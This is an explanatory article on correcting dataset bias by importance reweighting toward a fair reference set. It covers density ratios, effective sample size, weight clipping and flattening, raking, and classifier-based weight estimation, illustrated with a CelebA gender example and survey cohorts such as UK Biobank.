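# Reweighting a biased training set to match a fair reference set

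## What is a biased training set, and what is a fair reference set?

A biased training set is a lopsided collection of examples, and a machine-learning model trained on it tends to reproduce the lopsidedness. One remedy is reweighting, which leaves the collection as it is but makes some examples count more than others during training, so that the whole resembles a fair reference set. The reference set is a second, usually much smaller collection that somebody trusts to be fair.

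"Biased" is a statistical word here. It means that the examples come from a different distribution than the one the user wants, a distribution being a rule that gives every possible example a probability. Three distributions matter, and they are easy to run together:

- p_bias is the distribution that produced the training set.
- p_ref is the distribution that produced the reference set.
- p_target is the distribution that the user wants the model to serve or, if the model generates images or text, to reproduce.

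Users have samples from p_bias and p_ref. They usually have no separate sample from p_target, so they use p_ref in its place. This is correct only if the reference set represents the distribution they want.

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, built a simple example from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They split the photographs so that women made up 90% of the training set and half of the reference set. Suppose, for round numbers, that the training set holds 10,000 faces (9,000 women, 1,000 men) and the reference set 1,000 (500 of each). The aim is a model that generates new faces of women and men equally often, so p_ref and p_target match. The method doesn't use gender labels. Choi and colleagues used CelebA's labels, which have only two values for gender, to construct the two sets and to check the results afterwards.

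A dataset is biased only relative to a target. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) give the example of a single hospital's patients, who are a biased sample when the target is the population of the United States. The same records could be a good sample for predicting outcomes for that hospital's own patients. Problems arise when the model is used elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers used data from three healthcare systems, hospitals across the country adopted it, and critics later found that it generalised poorly.

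### How a training set becomes skewed

Some of the skew comes from who is invited to take part. UK Biobank, a database on the health of about half a million British volunteers, invited 9.2 million people between 2006 and 2010. All of them were aged 40 to 69 and lived near one of 22 assessment centres, mostly in cities. People under 40 and people in large parts of the countryside therefore could not join.

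Volunteering added further bias, since only 5.5% of those invited took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compares UK Biobank participants with census records for the same ages and areas. Only 4.4% of participants reported poor health, against 9.3% of the census sample, although the participants were about three and a half years older on average. About 90% of participants owned their homes, against 74% of the census sample. Volunteering also distorted relations between variables. Participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census the older group was more likely to. The American *All of Us* cohort also consists of volunteers, and *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* warns that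 associations found in it may not hold for the US population.

The reference set in this case is the census sample, which van Alten and colleagues restricted to the people UK Biobank could have invited, because those people were their target. For a researcher studying all British adults, the same sample would be the wrong reference, because p_ref would differ from p_target.

Scraped data involves no invitation, and its skew is whatever the web contains. LAION-5B is a collection of billions of captioned web images used to train image generators. For *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar drew about a million links from it, recovered 79,902 usable faces and ran two face-analysis programs on them. One program classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male and the other more than 70%, so this collection leans the opposite way from the CelebA example. By both programs' estimates,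 50 to 60% of the faces were White and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented. The gap between the programs is much larger than the sampling error of about half a percentage point, so even a plain description of p_bias depends on the measuring tool. Scraped text is skewed too. English made up 42.08% of a 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Russian came second with 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025).

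Collecting more data from p_bias gives a more precise estimate of p_bias, but it does not remove the bias. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a survey of American Facebook users from early 2021 that collected 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully run online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure.

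Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people detected in an earlier LAION collection. They then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mention particular categories of people. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The fit shows only a correlation, but it is fairly strong evidence that much of the skew in models comes directly from their training data.

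### What "fair" can mean

A reference set can be called fair if every group has an equal share, or if each group has the same share as in some real population. These definitions conflict, and the second depends on which population is chosen. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who Should Be Generated?* what share of the people a model generates should be women when a user requests "a CEO in the United States". Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and equal shares would give them 50.0%.

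The last two figures are nearly equal because women are about half the population. For smaller groups the difference is large. If a religion has 2% of a country's residents and the list has five categories, its reference share is 2% when shares match the population and 20% when all categories get equal shares. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this choice matters, using 51,840 texts from six language models across twelve geographic contexts. For race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, they scored how far the shares in the texts were from the residents' shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they rescored the same texts against equal shares, the typical score for a single combination of prompt and attribute changed by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

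The shares of current jobholders are right for simulating the workforce. They also carry the effects of past barriers and discrimination, so using them for every purpose makes reproducing those effects the goal. Residents' shares count each person equally but leave small groups nearly invisible. Equal shares make small groups visible, but they depend on how the categories are defined. If two categories each get half and one is then split in two, the members of the split category together get two thirds, although no person has changed. In some contexts equal shares look plainly wrong. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, where a system should not be penalized for failing to show women.

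Zheng and colleagues prefer residents' shares for ordinary, unspecific requests, but acknowledge that this rests on premises about whose representation counts, which others could reject. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, expect reasonable people to disagree about the target, so they built an image-generation tool that requires the user to declare one. Declaring a target lets others object to it but doesn't settle who is right.

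No algorithm can decide which reference set is fair. Reweighting tries to match the proportions in whichever set the user supplies, whether that is 50% women or 33%. Choosing the set is a value judgement that the user makes before any of the mathematics. Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that a dataset without bias may not exist. A reference set is then just a dataset that someone has good enough reasons to trust for a particular purpose.

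### Kinds of shift, and support

Many models predict an outcome y from an input x. A correction that works for one kind of difference between two datasets can fail on another, so it matters which part of the relation between x and y differs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the formal conditions for the first two kinds below.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), differs between the two sets, but the distribution of the outcome given the input, p(y | x), is the same. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) includes the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public places changes how many people smoke and how much they smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits.

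In label shift, by contrast, the distribution of outcomes, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs given the outcome, p(x | y), does not. (Kimura and Hino call this target shift.) During an influenza epidemic, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, but the disease causes the same fever and cough as in any other month. A patient with a fever is now more likely to have influenza than before, only because influenza is more common.

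Conditional shift is a change in the relation itself. The 2009 book mentions email filters that fail because spam has changed form since developers built the filters. Suppose spammers start to imitate invoices. A message that looks like an invoice was almost certainly genuine last year but is now probably a fraud. Old examples of such messages teach the filter the wrong answer, however many there are.

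The face example has no outcome y, because the model only generates images, but gender plays a similar part as an unrecorded label. The proportions of women and men differ between the two sets. In their theoretical analysis, Choi and colleagues assume that the women's faces in both sets come from the same distribution, and likewise the men's. Under this assumption, the difference between the sets is label shift with a hidden label. The assumption is reasonable because both sets come from CelebA. It would fail if the training faces came from film premieres and the reference faces from passport booths.

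The support of a distribution is the set of examples to which it gives positive probability. Men are rare in the training faces, but they are within the support of p_bias. If the training set came from a source with no men, men would be outside the support, and there would be no examples of them to give more weight to. In UK Biobank, people under 40 are outside the support. Choi and colleagues assume that p_bias and p_ref have the same support. Liu and colleagues make the slightly weaker assumption that whatever can occur in the target can also occur in the biased sample. Support is a property of the distribution, not the sample, so a group with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is within the support but may still be missing from a training set of 10,000.

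### Where the idea came from

Survey statisticians studied this problem first. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. A survey designer may want this, for instance to get enough large farms into an agricultural survey. Because the designer sets each unit's chance of selection, they can correct the imbalance afterwards by weighting each unit in inverse proportion to that chance.

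In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira extended weighting to predictive models, in work that Kimura and Hino identify as the source of the covariate shift assumption. Under this assumption, the training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs the model receives in use, and the weights are calculated by comparing the two. The difference need not be deliberate.

Choi and colleagues had even less information. They had a large biased set of images and a small unlabelled set that they treated as fair. Nobody can write down the distribution that either set came from, and they had no record of which group each image belonged to, so they had to estimate the weights by comparing the two sets.

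### Why not train on the reference set alone?

A fair reference set can be enough on its own for estimating a single percentage. In the vaccine surveys, 1,000 good responses gave a better estimate than 250,000 bad ones. But a face generator has to learn what hair, skin, glasses and lighting look like in all their combinations, and 1,000 photographs are far too few for that, so it needs the biased set as well. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

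Researchers often can't get a larger reference set. Liu and colleagues note that gathering fully representative medical records for the United States can be too expensive or logistically impossible, and may conflict with privacy rules. In other cases the reference set is large but lacks variables the model needs. The census sample that van Alten and colleagues used has more people than their UK Biobank data (687,491 against 491,268), but it could not replace UK Biobank. The two share only basic variables, such as age, education, housing and self-reported health, and the census sample has nothing on smoking or chest pain.

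The biased set also contains more examples of the scarce group than the reference set does. In the face example, it has 1,000 men and the reference set has 500, so discarding it would lose two thirds of the available men. Pooling the two sets keeps these men but barely reduces the skew, since 86% of the faces (9,500 of 11,000) would be women. Correcting the skew without losing these men requires giving them more weight in training.

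## How does reweighting make one dataset stand in for another?

Reweighting multiplies each training example's contribution to training by an importance weight. The right weight for an example x is the density ratio w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_bias(x). An example that is five times as common in the reference distribution as in the biased one gets a weight of 5, and one that is half as common gets 0.5. With these weights, the weighted average over the biased distribution equals the ordinary average over the reference distribution.

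### The identity

Training means adjusting a model to make its average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. The user wants a small average over the reference distribution, written E_ref[loss], but most of the available examples come from p_bias. Two lines of algebra connect the two averages:

E_ref[loss] = Σ p_ref(x) × loss(x)

= Σ p_bias(x) × [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] × loss(x) = E_bias[w × loss]

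The sums run over all possible examples. The first line is the definition of an average, and the second multiplies and divides by p_bias(x). The division requires p_bias(x) to be above zero wherever p_ref(x) is, which is the condition on support.

*proxymate* (2026), which describes tools for diagnosing and adjusting proxy estimates, proves the identity for any function with a finite average, not just the loss. If the examples also have an outcome y and the weights depend only on x, the proof also requires covariate shift. Replacing the loss with the constant 1 shows that the weights must average 1 over the biased distribution, which is a useful check.

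In the face example, suppose the user knows which photographs show women and which show men. The ratio then depends only on gender, because each gender's faces have the same distribution in both sets. A woman's photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a man's gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a model has an average loss of 0.2 on women's faces and 0.6 on men's, its plain average over the biased distribution is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.40, which is the average over a population that is half women and half men.

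### From the identity to a training method

A real training set is finite, so an average over its n examples replaces the average over p_bias. Training then looks for the model that minimises

(1/n) × Σ w(x_i) × loss(x_i)

Kimura and Hino call this importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation and credit it to Shimodaira. Most models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. An example's weight multiplies its contribution to each step, so a man's photograph counts nine times as much as a woman's (5/0.556 ≈ 9).

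The same weights are also needed in validation, where the user compares finished models on held-out examples. Take the model above, with losses of 0.2 on women and 0.6 on men, and a rival with a loss of 0.3 on both. The first model has the lower average loss on held-out examples from the biased set, 0.24 against 0.30, but the higher one on the reference distribution, 0.40 against 0.30. Weighting the validation losses corrects the ranking, at least on average. The weighted scores still aren't fully trustworthy. Kimura and Hino mention experiments from 2016 in which several weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

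Resampling is an alternative to multiplying losses. The user draws examples from the training set with replacement, picking example i with probability w(x_i) / Σ w, and trains on the draws without weights. The expected loss of one draw is Σ w(x_i) × loss(x_i) / Σ w, which equals the weighted average, but resampling adds some noise. A set of 10,000 draws from the example contains about 5,000 pictures of men, with each man appearing about five times, and omits about 57% of the women by chance. Drawing new samples throughout training gives the omitted women more chances to be included.

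A cruder method is rejection sampling, which Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) mention in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. It keeps each example with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. If the largest weight is M, it keeps one example in M on average. Here M is 5, so the user keeps all 1,000 men and about 1,000 of the women, which gives a balanced dataset of only about 2,000 images.

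### What the weighted images are worth

Weighting throws nothing away, but it also has a cost. When some examples count much more than others, the average depends heavily on those few, and chance differences between them no longer cancel out so well. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, from a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

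The effective sample size is n, the number of examples, multiplied by the squared mean of the weights and divided by the mean of their squares (the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). If the weights average 1, this reduces to n divided by the mean squared weight. The effective sample size equals n when all weights are equal, and any unequal weighting lowers it (*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, 2025). It falls towards 1 when one weight dominates.

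In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.556² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the 10,000 images are worth about 3,600 drawn directly from the reference distribution, compared with the 2,000 left after discarding. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) interprets the 3,600 as the average number of pairs drawn until both images in a pair are the same, if each image is drawn with probability proportional to its weight.

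Although the overall effective sample size is 3,600, the training set still contains only 1,000 different men. Weighting makes their photographs count more but adds no new information. If no man in the training set has both a beard and glasses, a weight of 5 will not produce that combination. The men all have equal weights, so for any question about men alone, the effective sample size is 1,000, the same as before weighting.

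An overall effective sample size can hide much worse shortages in parts of the data. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to estimating treatment effects from patient records, warns that the overall number can be acceptable even when there are almost no usable patients late in the follow-up period. It recommends calculating the number separately for each treatment and period. Users of a reweighted training set can do the same for each group they care about, if they have group labels.

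### Why a few huge weights are dangerous

The mean squared weight also governs how well a model can learn from weighted examples. Cortes and colleagues proved this for losses between 0 and 1 and weights that the user knows exactly. Take a model chosen before anyone looks at the n training examples, and let M be the largest possible weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on the reference distribution ≤ weighted training loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_bias[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

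The logarithms are natural. If training instead picks the best of N candidate models, log N + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ). The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the third term matters most when there is plenty of data. In the limit of a large sample, the effective sample size is n / E_bias[w²], so the third term is as large as it would be with that many unweighted examples.

With δ = 0.05, the two extra terms in the face example add up to about 0.042, compared with about 0.025 for 10,000 images drawn directly from the reference distribution. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound, under mild conditions on the weights and the candidate models. With some fixed, though very small, probability, at least one candidate's weighted training loss differs from its true loss by at least √((E_bias[w²] − 1) / (4n)). A tighter proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the squared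 weights.

Large weights sharply reduce the effective sample size because its formula squares each weight. Suppose one photograph among the 10,000 had a weight of 1,000 and the rest had 0.9 each. That photograph would make up a tenth of the training objective and cut the effective sample size to about 99. If it were blurred or mislabelled, no other photograph would have comparable weight to offset the error.

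Such weights can come from harmless-looking distributions. Cortes and colleagues consider training values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a target with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. A training value at the centre gets a weight of 0.1. A value four standard deviations out, about as far as 10,000 draws usually reach, gets a weight of about 275. A handful of outliers then determine which model is selected, even though the training sample covers the middle of the target very well.

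If both datasets follow bell curves and the weights have no upper limit, the mean squared weight is finite only when the training spread is more than about 0.71 of the target spread. In a simple two-dimensional classification task, the authors found that weighted training succeeded fairly quickly when the training spread was 0.75 of the target's. When it was 0.3, the error stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, even with 5,000 examples. They proved that learning is still possible with unlimited weights if the mean squared weight is finite, but their guarantee then tightens more slowly with the number of examples n, in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

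### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

The exact weights w(x) introduce no bias, but their variance is sometimes so high that slightly wrong weights give a better result. Cortes and colleagues extended their analysis to any positive weights u(x) used in place of w(x). The resulting error bound has a bias term, which is the average of (w − u) × loss, and a second term that grows with the mean square of u. Making the weights more equal raises the bias term and lowers the second term. Making them all equal amounts to ordinary training on the biased set.

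Normalising, the mildest change, divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the weighted shares in the sample add up to exactly 1. This introduces a small bias, but Cortes and colleagues showed that normalised and unnormalised weights are very close in large samples if the mean squared weight is finite. Normalising doesn't change the proportions between the weights, so the effective sample size stays the same and an example that dominated the set before still does.

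Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. The threshold is often arbitrary, but a user can also set it by the effective sample size they need. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* gives a procedure that picks the largest threshold that keeps the effective sample size above a chosen fraction of n. In the classification task with a spread of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. The large weights in that test were correct, and the examples carrying them were needed. They expect clipping to help more when the large weights are estimation errors. In the same test, dividing the weights into bands and giving each example the average weight of its band led to faster learning than using the exact weights.

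The relative density ratio builds the limit into the definition:

w_α(x) = p_ref(x) / [α × p_ref(x) + (1 − α) × p_bias(x)]

The relative density ratio divides the reference density by the density of a mixture of the reference and training distributions, where α is the reference distribution's share of the mixture. The weight can never exceed 1/α, however rare the example is in the training data. When α = 0, the weight is the ordinary density ratio, and when α = 1, every weight is 1.

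Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, chose the relative ratio because the ordinary ratio can grow without limit. They trained classifiers on two unlabelled sets with different shares of positive examples, plus a few examples from the target. Accuracy changed little with α. The method was 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate with weights than without in six of seven tests, and 0.3 points less accurate in the other. With larger image sets, weighting improved accuracy in only three of six tests. They did not test the ordinary ratio, so these results give little evidence about whether the relative ratio works better.

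Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Shimodaira proposed it to stabilise weighted training. In the face example, λ = 0.5 replaces each weight with its square root, so a woman's weight becomes 0.745 and a man's becomes 2.236. The 9,000 women then have a total weight of 6,708 and the 1,000 men have 2,236. This lowers the men's share from 50% to 25%, but raises the effective sample size from 36% to 80% of the training set.

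The table applies these methods to the face example. All shares are after normalising.

| Weights | A man's weight relative to a woman's | Men's weighted share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Exact | 9 | 50% | 36% |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 6.1 | 41% | 49% |
| Clipped at 3 | 5.4 | 37.5% | 54% |
| Flattened, λ = 0.75 | 5.2 | 37% | 56% |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 80% |
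| Relative, α = 0.5 | 2.3 | 21% | 89% |

With only two groups, all these methods have the same effect, which is to lower the ratio between the two weights. For example, clipping at 1.67 gives exactly the same result as flattening with λ = 0.5. The methods differ when weights vary from example to example, because clipping changes only the largest weights, while flattening changes every weight except those equal to 1.

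Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. For the earlier model, with losses of 0.2 on women and 0.6 on men, flattening with λ = 0.5 moves the estimated average loss from 0.40 to 0.30, an error of 0.10. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, flattening lowers the random error with 10,000 images only from about 0.007 to 0.0045, which is far too little to offset the error it adds. By the same rough calculation, flattening would help only with fewer than about 25 images. It makes more sense when some weights are in the hundreds, as in the bell-curve example. Training a model with many parameters is also more sensitive to noise than estimating one average, so the calculation probably understates the benefit of flattening in training.

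In *A Practical Approach to Reduce the Learning Bias Under Covariate Shift*, Tran and Aussem (2015) show analytically that an unweighted model, though more biased overall, can be less biased on examples with low weights. Their method therefore combines the weighted model with the unweighted one. In the face example, the low-weight examples are the women, whose 9,000 photographs count as only 5,000 under exact weighting.

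### How far to trust the effective sample size

A low effective sample size is a good reason for caution, but a high one is much weaker evidence that no problem exists. When the value is low, *proxymate* recommends labelling more examples where they are scarce, narrowing the target, or testing how much the conclusions change under other assumptions.

One reason is that the formula uses only the weights. Martino and Elvira start from a definition that compares the variance of a weighted estimate with that of an estimate from the same number of direct draws. The resulting ratio depends on what the user is estimating, and the standard formula only roughly approximates it. Suppose that in the face example half the men and none of the women have beards, while half the women and none of the men wear earrings. By the variance definition, the 10,000 weighted images are worth about 2,350 direct draws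 for estimating how common beards are in the reference distribution, and about 7,700 for earrings. For a trait that is equally common in both genders, they are worth 3,600.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports a similar spread for conformal prediction, a method that attaches error ranges to predictions. It compares three shifts with the same effective sample size, 7/16 of the sample. The formula predicted how much the share of outcomes inside the ranges would vary from sample to sample. This prediction was exact for one shift, but the actual variance was 12% higher for another and 27% lower for the third. The variance was higher than predicted when the large weights fell on examples with large prediction errors. These errors in the formula are tolerable for a rule of thumb. In Martino and Elvira's simulations with bell curves, however, the standard formula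 tended to overstate the true effective sample size. Formulas that penalise large weights more heavily came closer, though the best one differed between their two setups.

Equal weights can also hide the fact that a training set misses much of the target. Martino and Elvira describe samples that all lie in one far corner of the target, where the density ratio hardly varies. In the face example, if the training set had no men, every woman would get the same weight and the effective sample size would be 100%.

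Effective sample size can also mislead when the weights are estimated, because the formula doesn't account for errors in them. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, trained a neural network to estimate density ratios between two bell curves, for which the true ratios are known. When the curves were 1.5 standard deviations apart, the network's weights gave an effective sample size of 14.2% of the sample, while the true weights gave 10.5%. At two standard deviations, the figures were 4.3% and 1.8%. The network's figures were too high because it had underestimated the largest weights. Clipping the network's weights raised its figures further, to 16.4% and 6.0%.

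Enabe and Provasi had designed their method to control variance, with an optional penalty on the mean squared weight. After this test they concluded that the penalty would be counterproductive for a network of that size, because its large weights were already too small. On six real comparisons between datasets, two older estimation methods with default settings did even better on the diagnostic, with effective sample sizes of about 97%, because their weights were almost constant and so corrected almost nothing.

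Other diagnostics cover some of these gaps. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of language-model systems, reports the largest weight's share of the total and a measure of how quickly the largest weights tail off. Neither would detect weights that are too equal. To detect those, the user has to compare the weighted training set with the reference set directly, for instance by dividing the difference between their means on some feature by the feature's typical standard deviation. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* cites 0.10 as a common limit for this measure when comparing groups of patients, and warns that passing it proves little. For the share of women in the face example, the difference is 0.97 without weights and zero with the exact weights. Flattening with λ = 0.5 leaves it at 0.61, despite an effective sample size of 80%.

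## How are the weights found when neither distribution is known?

The weights are easiest to find when the user knows each example's group and the two sets differ only in how common the groups are. An example's weight is then its group's share of the reference set divided by its group's share of the training set. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and it produced the weights of 5 and 0.556 in the face example. It stops working when the groups are too fine. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 reference faces. Many of those combinations would have no reference face and would get a weight of zero by accident.

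Sometimes the user knows only the totals for each trait. A statistics office may publish how many residents are women and how many are under 40, but not how many are women under 40. Raking handles this case by correcting one trait at a time. It scales the weights to match the population's gender shares, then scales them again to match its age shares. The second step shifts the gender shares slightly, so raking repeats both steps until both sets of shares match.

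Suppose the 10,000 training faces fall into the four groups below, and the user wants half women and half people under 40. Scaling by gender gives the usual weights of 0.556 and 5. People under 40 then make up 59% of the weighted set, so the next step multiplies their weights by 0.85 and everyone else's by 1.22. Women are then 46.5% of the weighted set, and a few more rounds bring both shares to 50%.

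| Group | Training faces | Raked weight | Correct weight if the four groups are equally common in the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 7,000 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Women 40 and over | 2,000 | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| Men under 40 | 400 | 3.80 | 6.25 |
| Men 40 and over | 600 | 5.80 | 4.17 |

Raking matches the gender and age totals, but younger women and older men still each make up 35% of the weighted set instead of 25%. The method has one factor per gender and one per age band, so it cannot change how strongly gender and age are associated in the training set. It gives the right weights only if that association already matches the one in the reference set.

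Neither method helps if nobody recorded the groups. The methods below instead use the two samples to estimate the ratio of the two densities without estimating either density. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that estimating each density and then dividing tends to work poorly, because densities are hard to estimate, particularly when each example consists of many numbers. Dividing can also magnify a small error. If the true p_bias(x) is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight doubles.

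### Turning a classifier into weights

Choi and colleagues obtained their weights from a classifier, a model that gives each example a probability of belonging to a class. The procedure has four steps.

1. Label every reference example 1 and every training example 0.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label. Its output c(x) estimates the probability that x came from the reference set.
3. Turn the output into odds, c(x) / (1 − c(x)).
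4. Multiply the odds by γ, the number of training examples divided by the number of reference examples in the data used to train the classifier.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Write Y for the label and P(x) for the density of the two sets pooled together. Then

p_ref(x) = P(x | Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | x) × P(x) / P(Y = 1)

p_bias(x) = P(x | Y = 0) = P(Y = 0 | x) × P(x) / P(Y = 0)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

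w(x) = [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] × [P(Y = 0) / P(Y = 1)] = γ × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The density P(x), which would be hard to estimate, cancels. The last step assumes a perfect classifier, meaning that c(x) equals the true probability P(Y = 1 | x).

In the face example, the classifier gives the right weights without any gender labels. The pooled data contain 1,500 men, of whom 500 are reference faces. A perfect classifier that can recognise gender therefore gives each man a probability of 1/3 of being a reference face, or odds of 0.5. Since γ is 10,000/1,000 = 10, each man's weight is 5. For women, the probability is 500/9,500, the odds are 0.0556 and the weight is 0.556.

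It is easy to leave out γ by mistake. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) gives the same derivation, but its final formula omits γ and so is correct only for sets of equal size. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) gives the correction for unequal sizes and also rescales the ratios to average 1, which removes any remaining error of scale.

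Multiplying by γ is enough in theory to correct for unequal set sizes, but Choi and colleagues found that ordinary training led the classifier to assign every image to the larger, biased set. With ten training faces for every reference face, a classifier that does this is right 91% of the time without learning anything about the faces. They therefore put equal numbers from the two sets into every batch (the small group of examples used for one training step) and balanced the validation score in a similar way. With balanced batches, γ is 1, and the correct probabilities become 0.833 for a man and 0.357 for a woman. Multiplying by 10 as well would make every weight ten times too large, which matters here because Choi and colleagues trained their generator on both sets together and gave each reference image a weight of 1.

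The classifier does not need high accuracy to produce good weights. In the balanced version of the face example, the best possible classifier assigns all men to the reference set and all women to the training set, and is right only 70% of the time. If a classifier scores 95% on held-out images, the two sets differ in something besides gender. If it scores 95% only on the images it was trained on, it has memorised them, and its odds are useless as weights.

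### Checking the probabilities

The weights depend on the probabilities themselves, so the classifier has to be calibrated. About 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should come from the reference set. Errors near 1 distort the weights most, because a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99, while 0.999 means odds of 999. Choi and colleagues tested calibration on held-out images and found that most of their classifiers needed no correction. When a classifier does need it, they suggest Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve that maps the classifier's outputs to better probabilities.

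They call calibration a necessary but insufficient check. On balanced data, a classifier that gives every image a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every weight is then 1, so reweighting has no effect. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which applies the classifier method to advertising records, adds that the weights also depend on whether the features given to the classifier preserve the differences between the two sources.

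Choi and colleagues devised a stricter test for cases where the sets differ only in group proportions. They assume, as before, that each group's images have the same distribution in both sets, and also that no image could belong to two groups. The weight then depends only on the group, so the best possible classifier recognises the group and gives the matching probability. Its cross-entropy can be calculated in advance. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label).

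For balanced classes in the face example, the calculation is:

- Reference images are half men and half women, so their average loss is −(0.5 × log 0.833 + 0.5 × log 0.357) = 0.606.
- Training images are 10% men and 90% women, and the probabilities of the correct label are 1 − 0.833 and 1 − 0.357. Their average loss is −(0.1 × log 0.167 + 0.9 × log 0.643) = 0.577.
- The mean of the two is 0.591.

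Choi and colleagues' classifier reached a loss of 0.605. A classifier that has learned nothing and always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so theirs achieved about 87% of the possible improvement. When women made up 80% of the training set, the best possible loss was 0.642 and the classifier reached 0.650, or about 84% of the improvement. With four groups, defined by gender and black hair, the best possible loss was 0.619 and the classifier reached 0.654, only about half of the improvement. Choi and colleagues describe all these losses as very close to the optimum, which seems generous for the four groups. They also made the comparison with a reference set as large as the training set, the most favourable case they tried.

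Even a small gap in cross-entropy can hide a large error in the weights. Suppose a classifier gave every man a probability of 0.72 and every woman 0.40. Its loss would also be 0.605, but the weights would be 2.57 and 0.67, and men would make up 30% of the weighted set instead of 50%. Scattered errors on individual images that largely cancel out could produce the same loss, so the loss alone can't distinguish the two kinds of error. The average weight helps to tell them apart, since it should be 1 but is 0.86 in this example.

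The test requires the group proportions in both sets, but not a label for each image. Users who don't have the proportions can instead retrain the classifier several times to see whether the weights are stable, or check whether the weighted training set resembles the reference set. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* lists both checks alongside calibration.

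### Fitting the weights directly

Before neural classifiers became the usual choice, researchers developed several methods that fit the weights directly. In the formulas below, x_i is one of n training examples, z_j is one of m reference examples, and u is the estimate of w.

Kernel mean matching, from Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, chooses weights that make the averages of the two sets agree. Matching the average age alone would leave the spread of ages wrong, and Kimura and Hino point out that matching any finite number of such averages need not give the true ratio. The method therefore uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are and that implicitly stands for a very large set of features φ. It minimises

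‖ (1/n) Σ u_i φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²

with limits on the size of the weights and on their average. Roughly speaking, the weighted training set should have as many examples near any given point as the reference set has, in proportion.

The kernel width in kernel mean matching, which determines how close two examples must be to count as similar, is hard to choose. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, explains why the usual method, cross-validation, is hard to apply. Cross-validation fits a method on part of the data and scores it on the rest, but kernel mean matching gives weights only for the training examples it was fitted on and no formula for new ones. Scoring the final predictive model instead would be circular, because a fair score under covariate shift already requires the weights.

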